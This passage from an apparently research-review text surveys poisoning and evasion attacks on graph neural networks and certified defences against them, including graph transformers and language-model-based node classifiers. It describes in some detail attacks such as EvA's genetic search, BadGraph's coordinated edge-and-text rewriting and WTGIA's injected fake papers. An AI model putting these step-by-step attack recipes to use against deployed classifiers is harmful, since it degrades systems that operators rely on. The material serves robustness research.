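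The experiments used two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS with ten labelled nodes per class. Even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node, QPCert certified some predictions, and every GNN had a higher certified accuracy than the graph-blind baseline. When the attacker could alter only unlabelled nodes, which a graph-blind model never trains on, nearly all the GNNs still beat the baseline on Cora-ML for values of $\delta$ up to 0.1. The two weakest GNNs add up the values of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them. In artificial graphs, more edges made a GCN more robust to small feature changes but less robust to large ones.

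### Exact certificates for flipped labels

Labels are easier to handle than features in one respect: $Q$ depends on the features and edges but not on the labels, so an attacker who only flips labels leaves it unchanged. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this to build a certificate, later called LabelCert, that needs no loose bounds. The program still contains products such as $z_i = \alpha_i \tilde{y}_i$, where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the possibly flipped label. But because $\tilde{y}_i$ can only be 1 or −1, linear constraints can express the product exactly:

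$$|z_i| \le \alpha_i, \qquad |z_i - C\tilde{y}_i| \le C - \alpha_i$$

Each absolute value stands for a pair of linear constraints, which force $z_i$ to equal $\alpha_i$ if $\tilde{y}_i = 1$ and $-\alpha_i$ if $\tilde{y}_i = -1$. The program therefore finds the true worst case, so if a node fails the test, some permitted set of flips changes its prediction. This means that differences in test results between architectures come from the models rather than from looseness in the proof.

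The two-class version of Cora-ML had 20 training labels, so a budget of 5% allowed one label flip. With one flip, Sabanayagam and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE (one of the GNNs that sum neighbours' values) and 22.7% for the graph-blind model. With four flips, none of the models' predictions could be certified individually.

These figures assume that the attacker can choose different flips for each test node. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also computed exact collective certificates, which allow only one set of flips for all nodes. The table shows the share of predictions, right or wrong, that are guaranteed to stay the same. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear function, and GCN Skip-PC is a GCN with connections that bypass a layer.

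| Model | Cora-ML, 5% flipped | Cora-ML, 10% | Cora-ML, 15% | Citeseer, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 65.6% |
| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% | 69.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 75.2% |
| GCN Skip-PC | 84.4% | 58.0% | 49.2% | 81.2% |
| Graph-blind | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 65.2% |

APPNP was the most robust model on Cora-ML when one label was flipped, but GCN Skip-PC was well ahead on Citeseer. Many of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs. The clearest pattern is that using the graph helps against wrong labels, at least when the attacker can flip only a few. SGC ranked above the GCN on every dataset, so removing the nonlinear function did not make the model less robust.

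The certified share also almost stops falling at intermediate budgets. On Cora-ML, going from four flips to five lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points for SGC and APPNP, or two of the 250 nodes tested. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not establish the cause, but it may be that there are only two classes. A few flips might push almost every node into one class, leaving the nodes already in that class unchanged. Changing those nodes as well would mean swapping the two classes, which takes many more flips.

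### What the wide-network assumption costs

Both certificates are proofs about an SVM, and they apply exactly only to an infinitely wide GNN. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the outputs differ from the SVM's by at most a constant times $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. This bound shrinks slowly, since the ratio is 0.52 for 64 units and still 0.09 for 10,000. A positive result from the program therefore does not prove that a GCN of ordinary width is robust. An operator could avoid the problem by using the SVM itself, as the researchers did to obtain their results, but would then give up the usual network and its training loss.

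The programs also become very slow as the number of labels grows. LabelCert needs three yes-or-no variables per label, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) put LabelCert's practical limit at a few hundred training points. Neither QPCert nor LabelCert covers changes to the edges, the attack that most of this field studies.

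### PGNNCert: training on separate pieces

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, do cover edge changes, without analysing training. Their method, PGNNCert, uses a hash function to divide the edges of the training graph into $S$ groups, as GNNCert does at test time. But PGNNCert also trains a separate classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote. An added or deleted edge belongs to only one group, so it can alter the training of only one classifier. The other classifiers are the same as before if training is deterministic (with fixed random seeds, for instance).

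Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a node, with 35 votes for class A, 10 for class B and 5 for other classes. If an attacker changes 12 edges, at worst 12 votes move from A to B, and A still wins by 23 to 22. A thirteenth change could reverse the result. The prediction is therefore certified against any 12 edge changes, whatever architecture the classifiers use. The guarantee also applies when the operator computes it on a graph that an attacker has already altered. If the attacker changed at most 12 edges, training on the clean graph would have given the same prediction.

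An attacker who adds one node with 30 edges could spoil 30 classifiers in this scheme. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which splits each edge into two directed edges and groups these by the node they start from. All the directed edges that leave a new node fall in the same group, so the node can affect only one classifier, however many edges it has. An edge between existing nodes can now affect two classifiers, so the same vote certifies robustness to 12 added nodes but only 6 edge changes.

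Li and colleagues report small losses of clean accuracy. With 50 groups, a GCN's accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 83% on Pubmed, and rose from 66% to 67% on Citeseer. With 60 groups and the second version, 58.8% of Cora-ML's test nodes were classified correctly and certified against changes that alter up to 25 classifiers, which means 25 added nodes or 12 edges. They found PGNNCert better than earlier certificates but did not include the graph-blind baseline in those comparisons.

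### ST-GPA: filling in the missing edges and labels

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, made the missing comparison between PGNNCert and a model that ignores the graph. They ran the second version of PGNNCert with 60 groups, using its own code and data splits. Its certified accuracy under edge changes was lower than the graph-blind model's accuracy on every dataset, so an operator worried only about edges would do better to ignore the graph. The graph-blind model is also immune to added nodes if they carry no labels, as Li and colleagues assume. Gosch and colleagues add that PGNNCert's guarantee against feature changes holds only when classifying whole graphs, because in node classification every node appears in every group.

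They attribute the failure to sparsity. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, dividing 50,000 training images into 1,000 groups still leaves 50 in each, and the vote can certify half the test images against 392 flipped labels. Cora-ML has only 7,981 edges, so with 60 groups each classifier gets about 133, and more than 90% of the nodes in a group have no neighbours. In their tests, a plain ensemble of GCNs on Cora-ML became less accurate than the model that ignores the graph at about 30 groups. Labels are also scarce. With 843 training labels in 80 groups, each classifier has about ten labels for seven classes, and the ensemble's accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN. Fewer groups would help, but a vote over $k$ groups can never certify more than $k/2$ changes.

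#### How the method works

Their method, ST-GPA, has each classifier generate the data it lacks. The attacker may flip labels, add or delete edges, or do both, but cannot change features. ST-GPA can therefore assign each label or edge to a single group by hashing the features of the nodes involved. As before, a vote of 35 to 10 certifies the prediction against any 12 changes, counting label and edge changes together.

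Against flipped labels, ST-GPA divides only the labels, and every classifier sees the full graph:

1. Label propagation spreads the group's few labels along the edges, and the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive pseudo-labels.
2. A GNN trains on the enlarged set, and its 50 most confident predictions per class become further pseudo-labels.
3. A final GNN trains on all of them and casts the group's vote.

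On Cora-ML, the first step alone adds as many as 350 pseudo-labels to a group that starts with ten real labels. Reversing the first two steps generally worked less well, because a GNN learns little from ten labels.

To defend against edge changes, ST-GPA divides the edges into groups but keeps all the labels in each group. A first GNN trains on a group's few edges and predicts a class for every node. Link prediction then adds pseudo-edges between the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class, and a second GNN trains on the result. Standard link prediction methods fail here because they need more edges to learn from. ST-GPA compensates by adding up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph has. On Cora-ML, that would be about 160,000 edges, enough to outweigh many wrong links between classes.

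The proof still holds because each group's pseudo-labels and pseudo-edges depend only on data in that group and on data the attacker cannot change, so a poisoned item can still affect only one vote.

#### Certified accuracy against flipped labels

ST-GPA usually restored the ensemble's clean accuracy to 70–80%. The label version reached around 80%, and certified accuracy also fell more slowly than without pseudo-labels. When NodeFormer, a more recent model, replaced the GCN on Cora-ML with 40 groups, certified accuracy rose from 20% to over 70%.

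On a two-class version of Cora-ML small enough for LabelCert, ST-GPA's certified accuracy was 66.5% with 5% of the labels flipped, and LabelCert's was 68.7%. With 10% flipped, the figures were 36.2% and 32.6%. Neither method has a clear lead at 5%, because ST-GPA's result varied by almost 18 points between runs. LabelCert is exact for its own model, so where ST-GPA does better, its ensemble must be the more robust model. ST-GPA also applies to GNNs of any width and ran on ogbn-arxiv with 9,600 labels, far more than LabelCert can handle.

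#### Certified accuracy against edge changes

The structure version has a harder baseline to beat. The table shows clean accuracy without any partitioning when 30% of the nodes have labels.

| Graph | Graph-blind | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

With this many labels the graph-blind model does well, and on Citeseer it even beats the GCN. Gosch and colleagues count a structure certificate as meaningful only where certified accuracy is above this baseline. With 800 groups, ST-GPA met that standard on both Cora-ML and Pubmed, while partitioning without pseudo-edges started below the baseline on Cora-ML. But the lead is probably narrow. The reported clean accuracy of the structure version is about 76%, and an ensemble with that accuracy could be at most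 two or three points above the baseline on these two graphs.

It is also doubtful how much of that lead comes from the graph. With 800 groups, each classifier on Cora-ML receives about ten real edges. The average node has fewer than six links, so it has a real neighbour in at most about six of the 800 votes. The pseudo-edges must therefore come almost entirely from the features and labels, and ST-GPA's gain may mostly reflect a better way of learning from features. A stronger baseline would build pseudo-edges without using any real edges. Edge changes could not affect it, and comparing its accuracy with ST-GPA's would show how much the real links add.

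The label version does not have this problem, because all its classifiers use all the real edges and wrong labels can still harm a model that ignores the graph.

Gosch and colleagues used Meta-PGD, the 2022 poisoning attack, to choose edge changes against a single GCN, then applied those changes to an ensemble of 800 classifiers. The ensemble's accuracy hardly changed, but this adds little information, because the attack was not designed for the ensemble and a model that barely uses the original edges would be expected to hold up. Gosch and colleagues call for adaptive attacks on this kind of defence, which would have to account for the grouping and for the training of hundreds of classifiers.

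#### Limits

If an attacker can poison both labels and edges, the defence has to divide both into groups. On the smaller graphs, this leaves so little data in each group that about ten groups is the practical maximum, and with so few groups the ensemble has hardly any certified accuracy against even one change. Pubmed, with 5,915 training labels, could be divided into 200 groups, and the results were better.

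ST-GPA also depends on homophily, since it spreads labels along edges and links nodes that seem to share a class. In artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class.

Computing time matters mainly for the structure version. With as many pseudo-edges as original edges, one group takes 1.9 seconds on Cora-ML, or about 25 minutes for 800 groups. One group takes 68 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, and good results usually need many more pseudo-edges, so the researchers do not consider the structure version practical for graphs of that size.

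### Counting the flips behind each vote

Vote-based certificates assume that a single poisoned item is always enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many each classifier needs. Suppose five classifiers vote 4 to 1 for class A. The usual rule certifies the prediction against one flipped label, because a second could make the vote 2 to 3. But if each of the four classifiers needs at least three flipped labels before it changes its vote, the attacker needs six flips to change two of them, so the prediction is safe against any five flips.

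Finding those numbers requires a certificate for each classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute these certificates with a method that is related to LabelCert but faster. The method is exact for infinitely wide networks and runs in polynomial time under certain conditions. On CIFAR-10, using ten groups with these certificates guaranteed robustness to up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than using 1,000 groups without them.

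Needing fewer groups would be especially useful on graphs, where the data runs out quickly. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only images, and Gosch and colleagues note that the faster calculation lowers clean accuracy. The calculation also covers only changes to labels. If edges changed, each classifier's kernel would change too, the same difficulty that forced QPCert to use loose bounds.

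## 2024–2026: Graph transformers and language models

Most of the models described so far pass information along edges, from each node to its neighbours. Newer graph transformers let every node draw on every other node, linked or not. Other newer systems run each node's text through a language model, which either produces features for a GNN or classifies the node itself. Some of these models are harder to attack than a GCN, as one might expect because they depend less on any single edge, but others are more fragile.

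### How graph transformers encode the graph

A transformer computes new values for each node as a weighted average over all nodes, a step called attention. In node $i$'s average, node $j$ has the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}$$

where the score $w_{ij}$ comes from a learned comparison of the two nodes' current values. Nothing in this formula depends on the edges. Designers therefore supply the graph separately, usually through positional encodings, which are numbers that describe where a node sits in the graph.

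In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, published in its final form in 2025, researchers in Munich attacked five models:

- Graphormer adds a learned number to $w_{ij}$ for each possible shortest-path distance between $i$ and $j$, and a learned vector to each node's features for its degree.
- SAN describes nodes by the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and degrees. It also computes attention separately for linked and unlinked pairs.
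- GRIT uses the probability that a random walk from one node reaches another in a given number of steps.
- GPS uses Laplacian encodings too, and runs a GNN layer alongside each attention layer.
- Polynormer has no positional encodings. Its first layers attend only to neighbours and its later ones to all nodes.

### Making the encodings continuous

Gradient attacks such as PR-BCD require a model whose output is defined for fractional edges, such as an edge with weight 0.3. Graphormer's output is not, because it learns one number for distance 2 and another for distance 3, with nothing in between. Laplacian eigenvectors cause a different problem. When two eigenvalues are equal, many sets of eigenvectors are equally valid, and a tiny change to one edge can cause a sudden jump from one set to another.

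The Munich researchers built a continuous stand-in for each model, used only while searching for edges to change. Each stand-in has to give the same output as the real model on any ordinary graph, change smoothly between graphs, and need little extra computation.

For Graphormer, an edge of strength $a$ has length $1/a$. Suppose two accounts are three steps apart and the attacker adds a direct edge of strength 0.4. The distance between them falls to 2.5, and the stand-in uses the midpoint between the learned numbers for distances 2 and 3. At full strength, the distance would be 1, as with an ordinary edge. An edge weaker than one third would be longer than the existing path, so the distance would stay at 3.

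For attention over neighbours in SAN and Polynormer, they multiply each $e^{w_{ij}}$ by the strength of the edge. They use the clean graph's eigenvectors to estimate the effect of a change, instead of recomputing the eigenvectors. GRIT needs almost no adjustment because random-walk probabilities already vary smoothly with edge strength.

### How fragile the transformers were

The first test used CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with an average of 117 nodes in six groups. One node in each group has a label, and the model has to assign every other node to a group. The table shows accuracy after changes to 1% of the edges, or about 20 edges per graph.

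| Model | Clean | Random search | Gradient attack | Gradient attack, labelled nodes off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 62.9% |

Most of the changes involved the six labelled nodes, and forbidding such changes made the attack much weaker. Part of the damage therefore comes from the task, which makes every prediction depend on six nodes. At small budgets, all the transformers were more accurate under attack than the GCN and the graph attention networks, but they were also more accurate before the attack.

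The robustness ranking changed on a more realistic task, detecting fake news from retweet patterns. Each graph is a tree with the article at its root and the users who shared it below. The attacker could only add users from other articles' trees, with their real features, so every altered graph was a possible retweet tree. On celebrity news, adding 10% more edges lowered Graphormer's accuracy from 98% to 38%. In some cases, adding 2%, or one to three users in a tree of average size, halved a transformer's accuracy. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

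SAN held up well against the gradient attack, scoring 89.5% on celebrity news under the same 10% budget. But a random search lowered the score to 87.5%, so the gradient attack was probably weak, and a better one might do more damage. On a third task, classifying Reddit threads, edges chosen to attack a GCN also harmed SAN more than the attack designed for it.

### Adversarial training for transformers

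The researchers then trained Graphormer and a GCN against the user-adding attack. To save time, they used each batch of graphs four to six times in a row, updating both the attack and the model's weights on each pass. The GCN gained little robustness, but Graphormer, one of the most fragile models after ordinary training, became far more robust than the adversarially trained GCN on both fake-news datasets.

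This fits the earlier results for GPRGNN, which can also learn how much weight to give a node's neighbours. As with GPRGNN, it is unclear what the model learned. The attacker cannot alter the article at the root, so Graphormer may have become robust by relying on the article and ignoring the users. Comparing it with a model given only the article would settle this.

The training also takes a lot of compute. The attack processes graphs in a batch one at a time, so a batch of 32 requires at least 64 times as many model runs as usual, and the positional encodings need recomputing after every change.

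### Language-model features for a GNN

Cora's standard features record only which words a paper contains. A language model can turn the same text into numerical features that reflect its meaning, which a GNN can use instead. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight such encoders with three GNNs, making 24 models. They tested these on Cora, Pubmed, part of an Amazon product network, and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 onwards. They included Tape-arxiv23 because language models may have seen the older datasets, including the labels, during training.

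The attacker used Metattack to change 20% of the graph's edges before training, without knowing the model. The table shows a GCN's accuracy after the attack, with the standard features and with features from E5-Large, a fairly small language model fine-tuned for each dataset. The accuracies without an attack were calculated from the relative losses that Ma and colleagues report.

| Graph | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | E5-Large, clean | E5-Large, attacked |
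|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.6% | 84.4% | 80.6% |
| Pubmed | 86.2% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 84.7% |
| Amazon products | 66.0% | 63.8% | 85.0% | 83.2% |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 57.7% | 51.0% | 73.1% | 70.0% |

E5-Large's features were better in every row, but much of their advantage existed before the attack. On the Amazon graph, the gap was 19.0 points on clean data and 19.4 under attack. On Cora and Pubmed, more than a third of the final gap appeared only under attack, which is better evidence of robustness than the Amazon result.

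A larger language model did not always improve accuracy. With features from LLaMA-2, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as E5-Large, the GCN was 73.1% accurate on Pubmed under the same attack, slightly worse than with the standard features.

The attacks were also mild. Jin and colleagues had lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by seven points by changing 5% of the edges, about as much as the 20% budget did in this study. For Nettack, Ma and colleagues chose targets with more than ten links and allowed at most five changes, whereas the original attack allowed more changes than the target had links. None of the attacks was designed to target the encoders.

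#### Why better features help

Ma and colleagues attribute the robustness to the quality of the features. On Pubmed, 93% of the papers with the most similar E5-Large features to a given paper belonged to the same class as that paper, compared with 76% for the standard features. When the text nearly determines a paper's class, a few misleading neighbours in the graph matter less.

The same figure suggests that a graph-blind model using E5-Large's features would classify about 93% of Pubmed's papers correctly. The attacked GCN was 84.7% accurate, so an operator who expected this attack would probably do better to ignore the edges. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average, was 93.9% accurate under the same attack and was the most robust of the three GNNs overall. The most important comparison missing from the study is with a graph-blind model.

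To check whether leaked labels explained the results, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned E5-Large on training sets with increasing numbers of test papers. Accuracy under attack rose, but the relative loss stayed about the same, and the advantage over the standard features remained when the training set included no test papers.

### Language models that classify the nodes

A language model can also give the answer itself. *TrustGLM* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) tested systems that leave the language model unchanged and train a small network, the projector, to translate information about the graph into vectors that the model takes as input in the same way as words. LLaGA represents a node's neighbourhood as a fixed-length sequence, with one vector per position. GraphPrompter runs a GNN over the neighbourhood and passes the result to the language model along with the node's text.

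They planned Nettack's changes on a GCN and applied them after training, with a separate altered graph for each target.

| Graph | LLaGA, clean | LLaGA, attacked | GraphPrompter, clean | GraphPrompter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.8% | 50.0% | 67.7% | 60.5% |
| Pubmed | 89.0% | 56.6% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Amazon products | 73.1% | 30.2% | 80.0% | 77.8% |

A third system, GraphTranslator, was only 15% to 25% accurate on three of the four clean graphs, so its results say little about robustness.

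Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attribute the difference between LLaGA and GraphPrompter to their designs. Changing an edge alters both the contents of LLaGA's sequence and the Laplacian encoding attached to it. In GraphPrompter, it alters only the GNN's output, and the node's text reaches the language model unchanged.

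They also found a weakness specific to LLaGA. Its sequence has room for a fixed number of neighbours, such as ten, and placeholders fill the empty positions. A node with three neighbours therefore has seven placeholders, which an attacker can replace with unrelated nodes by adding links. Using several highly connected nodes from elsewhere in the graph lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 89% to 30% on Cora and from 90% to 76% on Pubmed. Nodes with few links have the most placeholders, so they are again the most exposed.

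Adversarial training had mixed results in Zhang and Sun's tests. It improved LLaGA's accuracy on Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, but it made both LLaGA and GraphPrompter considerably less accurate on the Amazon product graph. On Cora under Nettack, LLaGA's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.6% with one version of the training and to 36.5% with another, while GraphPrompter's accuracy rose by two to six points. LLaGA's adversarial training perturbed the vectors entering the projector instead of the edges, so it may have prepared the model poorly for edge changes.

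Zhang and Sun also attacked the prompt. Shuffling the list of possible classes lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy on an Amazon graph of computer products from 78.3% to 57.8%. This attack requires control of the operator's prompt, a much stronger assumption than being able to add a link.

### Why the studies disagree

Ma and colleagues describe language models as a source of robustness, while Zhang and Sun describe systems built on them as vulnerable. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of model. LLaGA and GraphPrompter both use language models, but the same attack on the Pubmed graph lowered one model's score by 32 points and barely changed the other's.

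The timing of the attack also matters. Olatunji and colleagues used Metattack to change 10% of Cora's edges. LLaGA's accuracy fell from 89% to 79% when they retrained its projector on the altered graph, and to 44% when they altered the graph only after training. Ma and colleagues tested only poisoning, the milder case for LLaGA. A GCN showed the opposite pattern in 2019, when Metattack's changes did serious harm only if the model trained on them. Retraining may teach LLaGA's projector to rely less on neighbours that have become uninformative, but nobody has tested this.

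Differences between datasets explain some of the rest. Pubmed may resist attack because its text reveals more about each node's class than Cora's does. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that Pubmed resists attack because it is sparser than Cora, but this seems less likely. Although a smaller share of Pubmed's possible edges exist, it has slightly more links per node (4.5, compared with 4.0).

One remaining disagreement is over whether LLaGA or GraphPrompter loses more when attacked with Nettack on Pubmed after training. Olatunji and colleagues measured a loss of 6 points for LLaGA and 9 for GraphPrompter, while Zhang and Sun found that LLaGA lost more. Olatunji and colleagues allowed changes to 10% of the edges, or about one change per test node, which could explain why LLaGA lost less than in Zhang and Sun's tests, but not why GraphPrompter lost more.

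In all three studies, the attacker chose the edge changes without using the language model. A better attack could only do more damage, so LLaGA's failures are solid evidence that it is vulnerable, but GraphPrompter's stability on Pubmed is much weaker evidence that it is robust.

### Changing text and edges together

A model that relies on text to resist misleading edges is vulnerable if the attacker can also edit the text. Ma and colleagues added a text attack that paraphrases the training papers. Combined with Metattack on Pubmed, the text attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 84.7% to 77.1% with E5-Large's features, but only from 74.1% to 73.4% with the standard ones. This reduced E5-Large's lead from almost 11 percentage points to less than 4.

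Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, coordinate the two kinds of change. Their attack, BadGraph, needs no access to the target model:

1. A GNN finds a small set of nodes very different from the target.
2. A language model deletes the target's link to its most relevant neighbour and adds a link to the least related node in the set.
3. The language model takes a keyword from the new neighbour's title and rewrites the target's title around it.

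The table shows accuracy under each part of the attack alone and under both together. TAPE is an encoder that uses explanations written by GPT-3.5, and Sentence-BERT is a smaller language model.

| Model and graph | Clean | Edges only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with Sentence-BERT, Cora | 87.1% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| GCN with TAPE, ogbn-arxiv | 70.2% | 68.5% | 69.2% | 66.1% |
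| GraphSAGE with TAPE, ogbn-arxiv | 80.8% | 80.1% | 52.7% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 reading a prompt, Cora | 71.9% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

The results in the edges-only column agree with those of Ma and colleagues, as rich features again gave good protection on ogbn-arxiv. GraphSAGE's position is reversed, however. Keeping a node's own features separate protects it from bad neighbours but exposes it when the attacker rewrites the node's own features, whereas the GCN dilutes the altered title with the text of the real neighbours.

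The attack's two changes, a new link and a keyword, work best when they point to the same class. On Cora, using different source nodes for the link and the keyword weakened the attack, raising the GCN's accuracy under attack from 56.0% to 63.9% and another GNN's from 47.0% to 71.0%.

Some of these answers may not be errors, because the instructions ask the language model for a new title that fits the other node's category. If the model succeeds, the title describes a paper on a different subject, and a classifier can reasonably follow it. Chen and colleagues show that the attack barely changes the graph's overall homophily, but this does not establish that the target's correct class is unchanged. The objection applies most strongly to DeepSeek-V3, because changes to the text caused most of its loss.

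### Injected nodes that need readable text

In the injection attacks of 2020 to 2022, the attacker set a new node's features directly as numbers. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead required the attacker to write text from which the features were computed. They attacked a trained GCN on three citation graphs and tried three ways of writing the fake papers they injected.

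The first attack finds the most harmful features and uses a trained model to convert them into text. The text is incoherent and matches the features poorly, because most lists of numbers do not correspond to any sensible text. At its strongest, this attack lowered accuracy on Cora from 87.2% to 65.8%, compared with 31.1% when the attacker could insert the numbers directly. The second attack uses GPT-3.5 to write papers that are off-topic or mix several topics. These papers are readable but did little harm, leaving accuracy at 80.8% or higher.

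The third method, WTGIA, uses features that record which of 500 words a text contains. The attacker chooses a harmful set of these words, and a language model writes a passage that contains them and avoids the rest of the 500. Against a defender using the same word list, WTGIA lowered accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48%.

Lei and colleagues also derive how many harmful words fit into a text that has to pass a similarity filter. If the target uses $k$ words from the list, the fake paper uses $m$, and their cosine similarity must exceed $c$, the fake paper has room for at most

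$$m - c\sqrt{mk}$$

words that the target does not use. With $k = 25$ and $c = 0.2$, a fake paper with 25 listed words can include 20 harmful ones, but one with 4 can include only 2. Longer word lists should therefore make stronger attacks. In practice, the language model left out more of the required words as the list grew, and on Cora and Citeseer the attack was strongest at around 50 words.

WTGIA depends heavily on guessing which features the defender uses. When the defender switched to a language-model encoder, accuracy on Cora under two versions of the attack was about 78%, compared with 87.2% on the clean graph. The defender can also let a language model classify the papers directly. Given the text of a Cora paper and some of its neighbours, with no labelled examples, the model was 78.6% accurate before the attack and 74.8% after it. Without the neighbours it was 67.9% accurate, so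 even the attacked graph helped. On Pubmed it was 89.8% accurate with or without the neighbours, so the defender could ignore the graph without losing accuracy.

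## 2025–2026: Evolutionary search and a large re-evaluation

Two studies published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. At the ICLR conference, Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented EvA, an attack that lowers accuracy by an average of about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. Their results suggest that researchers have overestimated the robustness of GNNs. In May, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark based on more than 453,000 training runs and concluded that researchers have overestimated how fragile GNNs are.

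### Why gradients mislead

Most attacks since 2019 follow the gradient, which estimates the effect of a tiny change to one edge. Zügner and colleagues showed in 2018 that adding or deleting the whole edge can have the opposite effect. The gradient also estimates each edge's effect as if all the others stayed the same, which is a problem when an attacker changes several edges.

Suppose a node has a margin of 0.3, and one unit inside the network outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. Either of two new edges would raise the margin by 0.1 and the unit's input from 0.2 to 0.8. With one edge, the margin is 0.4 and the node is safer than before. With both edges, the unit's input reaches 1.4, so it outputs 0.4. If the margin falls by twice that output, it becomes

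$$0.3 + 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.3,$$

and the model misclassifies the node. An attack that rates the edges separately would reject both. Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for cases in which the gradient misleads on Cora-ML, by sampling pairs of edges that share a node, and found several for every node.

### How EvA searches

EvA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it through selection and random variation. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, and no list is longer than the budget. With the usual settings, the search works as follows:

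1. Create 1,024 random lists, in which every pair includes at least one of the nodes under attack.
2. Apply each list to the graph, run the model and measure its accuracy on those nodes. The lower the accuracy, the fitter the candidate.
3. Choose parents by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the fitter one.
4. Combine two parents by cutting their lists at the same random places and swapping pieces. This step is called crossover. With one cut in the middle, the lists (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h) produce (a, b, g, h).
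5. Mutate the new lists by replacing about 1% of their pairs with random ones. Each new pair must include a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly.
6. Keep the best candidates and repeat from step 2, for 500 rounds.

Accuracy has no usable gradient, so earlier attacks had to maximise a substitute such as the tanh-margin loss. EvA can use accuracy directly because it only compares results. In an attack on a single node, however, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures, so EvA uses the tanh-margin loss too.

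A large graph has too many possible node pairs for a random search to cover well. EvA therefore splits the nodes under attack into groups and gives each group a share of the budget in proportion to its number of edges. It attacks the groups in turn, starting each time from the graph that the previous attack produced.

### How much more damage EvA does

The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML's test nodes, which joined the graph after training. The attack budget is 10% of the edges that touch these nodes. Unlike the other two attacks, LR-BCD also limits the changes at each node.

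| Model and training | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard | 64.4% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| GCN, adversarial with PR-BCD | 69.4% | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| GPRGNN, standard | 62.6% | 57.9% | 42.2% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with LR-BCD | 71.3% | 66.9% | 56.6% |

With half this budget, or about 76 edge changes, EvA lowered the standard GCN's accuracy from 81.1% to 53.0%. That is about 79 more errors among 281 test nodes, or roughly one per changed edge.

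Adversarial training still helps against EvA. In the table, it raised GPRGNN's accuracy by 14 points under EvA and 9 points under PR-BCD. Training against EvA itself worked no better than training against LR-BCD. With a 5% budget, EvA lowered the accuracy of a GPRGNN trained against EvA to 60.9%, and that of one trained against LR-BCD to 63.4%. The Soft Median also lost more accuracy to EvA than to PR-BCD, but EvA needed a budget of at least 20% to push it below the graph-blind baseline, compared with about 5% for many other models.

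Most of EvA's strength comes from its measure of fitness. A genetic algorithm that Dai and colleagues tried in 2018 used the model's loss as the fitness and could not compete with later gradient attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues started from a similar algorithm, which lowered the GCN's accuracy only to 76.9% with a 10% budget. Improving only the mutation lowered accuracy to 68.8%, using accuracy as the fitness lowered it to 48.3%, and making both changes lowered it to 42.0%. EvA was almost as strong with a margin-based loss, which PR-BCD already uses, so the choice of loss does not fully explain EvA's lead over PR-BCD. A likelier explanation is that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima. Giving it more memory or more steps hardly helped, while EvA kept improving with larger populations and more rounds.

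Splitting the task matters most on ogbn-arxiv. With a 10% budget, EvA lowered accuracy to 63.5% without splitting and 47.6% with it. With a 1% budget and no splitting, EvA was no better than PR-BCD (66.9% accuracy against 66.3%). Splitting also made PR-BCD much stronger, but EvA still lowered accuracy more.

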